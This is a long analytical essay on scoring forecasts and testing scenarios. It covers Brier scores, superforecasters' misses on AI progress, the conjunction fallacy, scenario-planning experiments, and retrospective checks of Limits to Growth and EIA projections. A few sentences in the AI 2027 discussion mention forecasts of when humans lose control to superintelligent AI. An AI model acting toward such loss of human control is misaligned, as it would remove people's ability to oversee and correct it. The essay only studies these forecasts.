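The average is 0.41 ÷ 3, or about 0.14. A person who said 50% every time would have averaged 0.25. A pundit who called the election and the rate cut certain and the treaty impossible would have averaged 0.33, which is worse than the person who always said 50%, even though the pundit was right two times out of three.

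Forecasters might still be able to improve their scores by saying something other than what they believe. Under the Brier score they can't expect to. Suppose that the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q. The event happens with probability p, and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

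(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The expected score is therefore lowest when the forecaster states the true chance. Nobody knows the true chance of a war, but the same algebra works if p is the chance the forecaster believes. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because forecasters minimize their expected score by stating what they believe.

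For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they forecast 30%. Forecasting 10% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and forecasting 0% raises it to 0.30.

The squaring is essential. If the score were just the gap between forecast and outcome, the expected score for an event with a 30% chance would be 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q. That is lowest at q = 0, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by calling the event impossible. Anyone who thought the event more than 50% likely would likewise do best by saying 100%, so the scoring would encourage the overconfidence that Tetlock found in his experts.

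### Calibration and telling events apart

A Brier score measures two skills together. One is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur. The other, which forecasting researchers call discrimination or resolution, is giving high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to those that won't.

Three questions are too few to judge either skill, so imagine a hundred, on which 40 of the events happen. Three forecasters answer all of them:

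| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% on every question | Perfect | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% on fifty questions, where 35 events happen, and 10% on the other fifty, where 5 happen | Perfect | 0.15 |
| Carla | 100% on Ben's likelier fifty and 0% on the rest | Poor | 0.20 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but no one could use them to decide which event to prepare for. Carla exaggerates her confidence, but she separates the events exactly as well as Ben does and still scores better than Ann. Her problem is also easier to fix than Ann's, because anyone who has seen her record can read her 100% as 70% and her 0% as 10%, which turns her forecasts into Ben's.

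Tetlock's experts had something of Carla's fault without much of her skill.

### The intelligence tournament

The study had measured how well experts forecast, but it left open whether people could learn to forecast better. The US intelligence agencies had a reason to find out, because they had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Their research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events in world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one group, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events.

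In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) credited the group's accuracy to training, teaming and tracking. The training taught people to correct common biases and to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. It took less than an hour, and over the four years trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. In teams, forecasters shared information and explained their reasons to one another. Tracking meant picking out the top 2% of forecasters each year, whom Tetlock's group called "superforecasters", and having them work together.

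The group also combined individual forecasts by computer, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the average away from 50%. Arc Digital gives the example of an average of 80% becoming 95%, and 30% becoming 15%. The adjustment accounts for evidence that is spread across the group. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for the same conclusion, and each says 80%, someone who had seen all ten pieces would be more confident than 80%.

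The Good Judgment Project won the tournament, and Arc Digital reports that it was at least a third more accurate than the other research teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that it also beat the simple average of the crowd. Ciocca and three colleagues write that forecasters with only public sources outperformed intelligence analysts on the same questions. They were arguing for the government to adopt the project's methods, and one of the four, Michael Horowitz, had worked on it.

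Luck can't explain much of the superforecasters' accuracy. In most contests, people who do best one year fall back towards the average the next, because some of them were lucky. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions and did not fall back in either of two successive years. It is harder to say how much of that accuracy came from their own ability, because the project had also put them in teams with other excellent forecasters.

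Tetlock was fairly modest about the results. In a class published by Edge (2015), he said the glass was either one-third full or two-thirds empty. Researchers had learned to score and improve forecasts of messy real events, but tournaments were still a long way from settling policy debates. The US agencies had ended nearly all their forecasting programmes by 2021. Ciocca and colleagues blame bureaucratic resistance, including from people who feared for their careers. Britain started a similar tournament for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020 but does not publish its results.

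### Distant events and rare ones

A four-year tournament can only score questions that close within four years. Arc Digital reports that in Tetlock's work, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years out. Many of the claims people most want to judge, including most claims about AI and human survival, concern later dates.

Researchers hoped that people who forecast the near future well would also forecast the distant future better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity up to 2100. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those 38 and how worried they were about long-term risk. This does not prove that short-term skill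 is useless for long-term questions, but at present nobody can use it to decide whose views on those questions to trust.

Errors about rare events are also hard to detect by scoring. A forecaster who says q when the true chance is p can expect a penalty only (q − p)² larger than that of a forecaster who says p. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the expected difference in penalty is 0.000081. It would take an enormous number of such questions to reveal the error, but a tenfold error would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on preparation.

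A forecaster who always predicts no change can look excellent for years. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Wack similarly complained that forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right.

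Scenario planners have a good case here. Ciocca and colleagues describe a US Naval War College game in September 2019 about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities. They regret that it produced no probabilities, since the coronavirus pandemic began months later. But a sensible forecaster in September 2019 would probably have given a low chance of a pandemic within the year, and an official who saw only that number might have done nothing. The game at least made its players think about the decisions they would face.

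### Questions that leave out what matters

Strict resolution criteria can also make a question diverge from what people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month, using a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). In August and September 2025, the institute asked them for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025), the experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

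Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave 2% for 2027 on a question about solving a Millennium Prize Problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that "solved" meant recognized by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. He called finding this detail "super satisfying" because it let him lower his forecast almost to zero and improve his eventual Brier score.

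In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Under the two-year rule, the Clay Institute can't recognize the solution before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 should still be no. If it is, Mayland will score 0.0004. A forecaster who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rule and said 70% would score 0.49.

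Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls that estimate "woefully off", although it would score very well under the panel's rules. Todd is right about what most readers want to know: whether they should have expected AI to do this kind of mathematics by now.

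The difficulty is worse for AGI. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The newer panel asks when a majority of its own members will agree that AGI exists, using a definition it supplies. Anyone can check the answers to both questions, but forecasters must predict the opinions of Bostrom or the panel as well as the technology.

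Forecasting researchers know about this and treat writing questions as a skill. Mayland warns that if a question is badly defined, a hundred people may forecast a hundred different questions. Asking several questions about the same development would help, since they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

### How scored forecasts of AI have turned out

Superforecasters have a poor record on AI so far. The 2022 tournament included questions about three tests of AI models and about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The percentages below are the chances each group gave to the actual outcomes.

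| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who answered 2.3% on the Olympiad question would have a Brier score of about 0.95, almost the worst possible. The four results are weaker evidence than they look, because all of them depended on the same surge in AI progress. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The forecasters were also not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected clean hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than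 they did.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious as well. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the panel forecast what this length would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

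Todd compares many such forecasts with events up to October 2026 and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had reached 94% by September. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasts in a separate survey about 2025 were more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

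Todd suggests that some of these misses happened because AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The tournament's training taught forecasters to start from past cases and adjust cautiously. That works well for elections and treaties, where most years resemble the last, but it worked badly for AI because progress kept accelerating.

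This is a good reason to be sceptical of superforecasters on AI, but not of scoring. If they had only said that AI "might make significant progress", they could now claim to have been right. Because they gave numbers, everyone can see how much too cautious they were, and Todd was able to correct his method by the end of 2025.

Forecasters have done better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Success at one kind of question may not carry over to the other. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with strong records on AI succeeded largely by taking graphs of technical progress seriously, and that the same methods often fail for politics, the economy and culture. AI 2027 makes claims about both technical progress and politics, so even a perfect record on benchmarks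 would be little reason to believe its account of what the US and Chinese governments will do.

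## Does a detailed story make people judge the future better or worse?

A detailed story about the future is less likely to come true than a vague one, because more things in it can turn out wrong. But people often find the detailed story more believable, and in 1982 two psychologists showed that even professional forecasters do. The evidence is mixed on whether working through several stories improves people's judgment.

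### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The steps in a good story aren't independent. If an AI company automates its programming, for example, its research will probably speed up too. The 80% figures already allow for this, because each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If 80% were the chance of each step considered alone, multiplying would be a mistake, and the chance of all ten happening could be as high as 80% if they always happened together.

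Authors can make a story more probable by choosing steps that follow closely from one another. Adding a step can't raise the story's probability, and it lowers it unless the new step is certain given the others.

The 11% is the chance of that exact story. The chance of its ending is higher, because superintelligence could also arrive without China stealing anything or a committee voting 6–4. A critic who multiplied the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027 and concluded that superintelligence was unlikely would be mistaking the chance of the story for the chance of its ending.

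The AI 2027 team knew that adding detail made its story less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team had made itself choose specific goals for its fictional AI, and recalled giving those goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. By that estimate, the whole story can be at most about 20% likely. Lifland thought the detail was worth it because, although vague claims are more likely to be true, specific ones give other people something to disagree with and build on.

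Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, noted that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Adding detail to a story is therefore fine if readers lower their estimate of its probability to match, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments showed that people often raise it.

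### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

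The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten.) The second figure should not have been higher than the first, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

They found the same pattern with other questions:

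| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet suspension, with or without an invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption, with or without a dramatic price rise | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, with or without a Californian earthquake as its cause | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

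All these events are improbable, so the results don't show that a story could triple an estimate that started at 30%.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to the link between cause and effect. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and people asked how likely both events are get drawn towards the probability of a break given an invasion, which is higher. In another experiment, they told students that a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% made the error. This is awkward for scenario planners, who build their stories by linking causes to effects.

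### Was it really a mistake?

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The story about Poland may also have improved the second group's judgment. Someone who had not thought of an invasion could reasonably raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after realizing that an invasion might cause one, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. The oil question gives this reading some support. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

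But this can't be the whole explanation. The students who answered the question about Mr. F. saw both statements side by side, so they had the same information when judging each one, and most still chose the impossible answer.

Tversky and Kahneman used bets to test whether people had misunderstood "probable" and chosen the statement that told them more. Students were shown a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red, or on the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, so it is at least as good a bet. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one, which has a more typical mix of colours.

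Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes a broader challenge from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper contains evidence for this. When they asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had suffered heart attacks, and what percentage had suffered heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. The share fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

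Gigerenzer was therefore right that the wording matters a great deal. But people who read a story about the future don't usually see a hundred futures to count, or a shorter version of the story to compare it with. They are more like the forecasters in Istanbul, so the original result is still a good reason to be cautious about scenarios.

### Canada at 158%

Scenario planners could reply that they give people several contrasting stories, so that no single one dominates their thinking. Consultants were selling companies scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tested the idea by having some of his political experts do similar exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, according to the economics website Econlib (2006).

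Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock's explanation was that experts broke a vague possibility into specific ones, such as Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Each story seemed plausible while the expert was thinking about it, and the alternatives became hard to keep in mind.

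The scenario exercises most affected the foxes, the experts who draw on many ideas and had forecast best in the main study. Overcoming Bias reports that the foxes' accuracy fell after the exercises, while the accuracy of the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, did not change. The hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory. According to Econlib, the foxes who specialized in the country concerned did worst, probably because they knew enough to make each story convincing.

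Probabilities that add up to 158% are an error whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, since it comes from only two topics. The exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, but if Quebec's close referendum had gone the other way, some of those inflated probabilities would have looked accurate.

### Evidence that scenarios help

The best-known evidence in favour of scenarios comes from four experiments that the management scholar Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, two on people's confidence and two on the consistency of their beliefs. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident in their forecasts.

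To Schoemaker, scenarios seemed to help by using one bias against another, not by making people reason better. A manager who is too sure of the usual outcome hears a vivid story about an unusual one and overestimates its chance because of the conjunction fallacy. The two errors partly cancel out.

This may also explain Tetlock's results. The foxes were already fairly open to other possibilities, and the stories made them too open. The hedgehogs were more overconfident, but they ignored the stories. A company that uses scenarios to correct overconfidence may therefore have the least effect on its most overconfident people.

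Other experiments don't all agree with Schoemaker's. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments, including Schoemaker's, all of which used students. In another, by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read scenarios were *more* confident than a control group. Kuhn and Sniezek's design was better than Schoemaker's in having a control group, but their students knew less about what they were forecasting. In the third, by Meissner and Wulf, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and participants said they had made better decisions.

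Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops for experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning evaluating the investments under one scenario. In the afternoon, everyone heard about the other scenarios. The experts recorded their recommendations and confidence before the workshop and at the end.

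At an ocean port, 69.5% of the judgments changed, but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. At a state transport department, 55.1% changed, again with no significant overall shift in confidence. So scenarios changed the experts' judgments without making them more or less confident on average. After working on a single scenario, experts became more favourable to investments that would be useful in that scenario and less favourable to those that would not.

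That last result should concern anyone who publishes only one story. Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group because the agencies were using the experts' advice, and some opinions might have changed after any day of discussion. But they assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer, so a shift that depended on the scenario is harder to attribute to discussion alone. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making the investments, as planners hope, though nobody will know for decades whether they chose well.

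The intelligence tournament that Tetlock's group won provides a stronger test. In its first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. In scenario training, people learned to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but they also learned not to overpredict change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The average Brier scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

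| Forecasters and period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Individuals, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Individuals, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training forecast significantly better than those with no training, and people with probability training did even better. In these two groups, most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. The organizers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

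This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve forecasts, because the groups were large and random, and the researchers scored the answers against real events. But the forecasters made up their own scenarios after being warned about the mistake Tetlock's experts had made, and the average question was open for only 102 days. None of these experiments gave people one long, polished story like AI 2027 and compared their forecasts with those of people who hadn't read it.

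### Why a smooth story looks too fast

Tversky and Kahneman warned that stories can also make failure seem too unlikely. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story. Failure is harder to imagine as a story because it can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. In the ten-step example, at least one step fails 89% of the time, but the chance that any particular step is the first to fail is never more than 20%.

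An author who writes down the most likely outcome for every month will have the same problem. Suppose the wild event to which Lifland gives a 3% chance each month is a disruptive one, such as a war that cuts off the supply of computer chips. There are 33 months from April 2025, when AI 2027 came out, to December 2027. The chance of no disruption in that time is 0.97³³, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

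The quiet story is still more likely than any other single story. A story whose only disruption comes in March 2026 has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97³², or about 1.1%. The quiet story is about 32 times as likely, even though it will probably turn out to be wrong.

Max Harms makes this criticism in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He largely agrees with AI 2027 about the danger but calls the story "unrealistically smooth". People make the same mistake when they plan a job by imagining each step going normally, and so underestimate how long it will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

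Harms argues that disruptions would delay superintelligence on average. A hardware breakthrough might bring it forward a little, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilization could delay it by far more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all disruptions bring it forward by two months and the other half delay it by ten. The average disruption then delays it by four months. At a rate of 3% a month, an author should expect about one disruption in 33 months, so on average superintelligence would arrive about four months later than in a story with no disruptions.

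Harms thought 2028 was the most likely year for humans to lose control, slightly later than in AI 2027, but put the median around 2030 or 2031. Disruptions would have to be much more frequent or more serious than in this example to explain a gap of two or three years. Some of the gap probably comes from ordinary uncertainty about how hard the technical problems are.

Harms predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast because some unlikely event it left out would have happened, and wished that AI 2027 had warned readers of this more visibly. This resembles "the timing was off", one of the excuses Tetlock collected from his experts, but Harms gave it in advance and named a cause that people can check. The explanation will be a good one if the dates in AI 2027 slip because a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, but not if they slip only because AI research went more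 slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

Lifland accepted some of the criticism on AXRP, saying that the team had tried not to make the story too normal but probably hadn't gone far enough, and added, "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening." To sample them, the author could draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each month and write in a disruption whenever it was 3 or less. The story would then contain about the right number of strange events, though they would almost certainly not be the ones that actually happen. As Lifland noted, critics could then attack the story for including something so improbable. Because of the conjunction fallacy, readers who found an invented war convincing might instead think it more likely than the team did.

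## How have earlier scenarios fared when checked against events?

Experiments can measure how a scenario affects its readers, but checking its accuracy requires comparing it with what later happened. Most writers of well-known scenarios denied that they were predicting anything, so whoever checks one has to decide which sentences to treat as claims and how close counts as right, usually after seeing the outcome.

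### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations is one of the easier cases to check, because they called the innovations almost certain. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds grade the list. According to Muehlhauser, they gave each item a 1 if it was a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 if it was a good prediction that had come true, a 3 if it might still happen, a 4 if it was wrong, and a 5 if it made them ask, "What were they thinking?" Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

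This rule is strict. If seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. The scale also combines whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the prediction was. But the futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, later assessed the list alone and got a similar result, finding that 49% of the items had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. His check was not fully independent because he already knew Albright's figure, but the averaging rule probably doesn't explain the low hit rate.

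If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 90% chance, which is roughly what their wording implied, 45 of the hundred coming true would have given them an average Brier score of 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. That is far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser notes that even untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. But he found no poll of other experts from the 1960s to compare with the list, so Kahn and Wiener may have been no worse than their contemporaries.

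Some items were too vague to grade. The judges mostly agreed on direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, but not on new techniques for keeping physically fit. The list in Daedalus also includes "some control of weather or climate", and it is hard to see what would have made that false.

Albright sorted the items into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication had come true, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

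Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and kept doing so. Lower costs let more people experiment with the equipment, which led to further improvement. Albright therefore advises forecasters to look for sustained trends. But lasting trends are easier to identify in hindsight. The economist John Kay points out that someone writing in 1966 could also have extended the trends in new materials, transport and medicines, and would have expected far more change than there was.

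### Which run of the model is the world following?

The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team built World3, a computer model of how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another between 1900 and 2100. They varied its assumptions to produce a set of scenarios, or runs. In the "standard run", which assumed that the relationships of 1900–1970 would continue, the economy grows into the 21st century and then collapses.

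*The Limits to Growth* says its graphs are predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", and show how the system tends to behave, not its state in any particular year. Many critics ignored this and faulted the book for a forecast it didn't make. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, describes a widespread claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000. Even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated this claim, though the downturns in the book's graphs all come after 2000.

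Turner compared three runs with data for 1970–2000: the standard run, a "comprehensive technology" run with almost unlimited resources and much less pollution, and a "stabilized world" run in which people also have smaller families and buy fewer goods. He generally set the data equal to the model in 1970 and measured how far the two diverged.

The standard run fitted best. Its figures for 2000 were within about 5% of the data for food per person and within 15% for industrial output per person. The technology run's figure for health and education services was 35% too high judged by electricity use and 80% too high judged by literacy. The stabilized run's population figure was about 25% too low. The standard run's success was partly luck, since its population figure was close only because its errors in birth and death rates cancelled out.

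Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* repeated the comparison with a 2004 version of World3 and ten variables. She renamed the standard run "business as usual" and added a version of it with twice the resources. For each variable, she treated a run as fitting if the gap between model and data was within about 20% in the latest year, 50% for the rate of change over the latest five years, and 20% for the typical gap since 1990. She then counted how often each run came closest, allowing ties.

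| Run | How it ends | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run down | 4 |
| Business as usual, twice the resources | Collapse caused by pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse, as technology becomes too costly | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

No run fitted the data for two of the variables well enough to count as a match. Growth stops within a decade or so in both of the best-fitting runs, but one ends in collapse and the other in a gentler decline. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of those outcomes to expect.

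The ranking is also fragile. On human welfare, the technology run ranked first only because the gap in its rate of change was 40%, while two other runs slightly exceeded the 50% limit, at 62% and 67%. When a quantity has hardly changed, dividing by that change produces very large percentages. For humanity's ecological footprint, the gaps in the rate of change ranged from 247% to 940%.

All four runs also erred in the same direction on some of the most important variables, with higher death rates than the real world and 10–15% less food per person. Errors of that size count as a good fit under the 20% limit, but they matter in a model meant to warn of scarcity. Herrington did not compare the runs with a simple rule such as extending past trends, which a forecasting researcher would have asked for first.

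### Why several runs can fit for decades

The runs resemble one another for a long time because the modellers tuned World3 to historical data, which every run roughly reproduces, and because the runs differ mainly in assumptions that matter later. In the version Herrington used, for example, the new policies in the stabilized run don't start until 2002.

World3 also contains thresholds. In the original model, industry uses 5% of its capital to extract resources until nearly half of them are gone. The share then rises steeply and reaches 60% when a quarter of the resources remain, which leaves much less capital for growing food and replacing factories.

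Suppose two worlds are identical except that one has twice the resources. If resource use grows by 4% a year, the total used so far doubles about every 18 years, so the richer world uses up half of its resources only about 18 years after the poorer one does. Until the poorer world approaches its halfway point, the two economies look almost the same, and people could not work out which world they were in, however much data they collected. Herrington found that her four runs diverge much more after 2020, so most of her data came from the years when the runs were hardest to tell apart.

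In his 2014 paper *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner eventually put the onset of collapse at about 2015, when industrial output per person begins a sharp decline in the standard run. That decline did not happen. The economist John Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, called the prediction "a pretty big call", since 2015 was then less than four months away.

Ugo Bardi, who is sympathetic to the model, writes in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025) that models are not predictions. But he accepts that the original timing for the fall in industrial production, between 2010 and 2020, was "a little too early". *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) had already adjusted the model to fit newer data, and the adjusted model again showed a collapse in the coming decade.

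Updating a model is sensible, but if every update postpones the collapse by another ten years, no data will ever count against the prediction. The 1972 team could still be right that growth will overshoot and collapse this century, and they stressed that the timing was uncertain. To make that claim testable, its defenders would need to name a year by which growth must have stopped.

### Official projections of energy use

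The EIA forecasts oil prices a year or two ahead, but its *Annual Energy Outlook* looks decades ahead. The agency calls the outlook's figures "projections," which the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes as statements of what could happen under specific assumptions, "not statements of what will happen." The agency still compares past editions with the actual figures and publishes the differences. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* covered editions going back to 1982.

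For most quantities, the agency takes the percentage difference between each projection and the outcome, ignores whether the projection was too high or too low, and averages the results. This works badly for quantities near zero. If an edition projected net natural gas imports of 3 trillion cubic feet and the real figure was 0.1 trillion, the error would be 2,900%, although the difference would be only about a tenth of what the United States burns in a year. EIA notes that its average error for net gas imports rose sharply as the country went from importing gas to exporting it.

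The main projection, or reference case, also assumes that current laws will stay in force, so it can turn out wrong because the model was poor or because the law changed. In the mid-2010s the agency's reference case included the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on emissions from power stations. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Looking Back on Accuracy of Past Forecasts*, the agency also prepared a case without the plan. The plan was defeated in the courts and in politics and never took effect, so the case without it is the fairer test of the model.

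The agency wrote down both cases beforehand, so it could not invent a convenient exception afterwards. Its claim that it isn't predicting is therefore much easier to accept than Kahn and Wiener's.

### The dispute over climate probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published forty scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 and declined to say how likely any of them was. Its 2001 assessment used them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't use such a range without knowing whether the upper end was likely or remote. Schneider argued that if the experts did not supply probabilities, other people would make up their own.

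Those probabilities could easily differ. A reader who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will give warming of more than 5°C an 18% chance, while one who thinks the middle is most likely, with the odds falling steadily towards both ends, will give it about 7%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate probabilities in nature from repeated measurements, but that emissions depend on human choices and the 21st century will happen only once. They feared that invented probabilities would give a false impression of knowledge.

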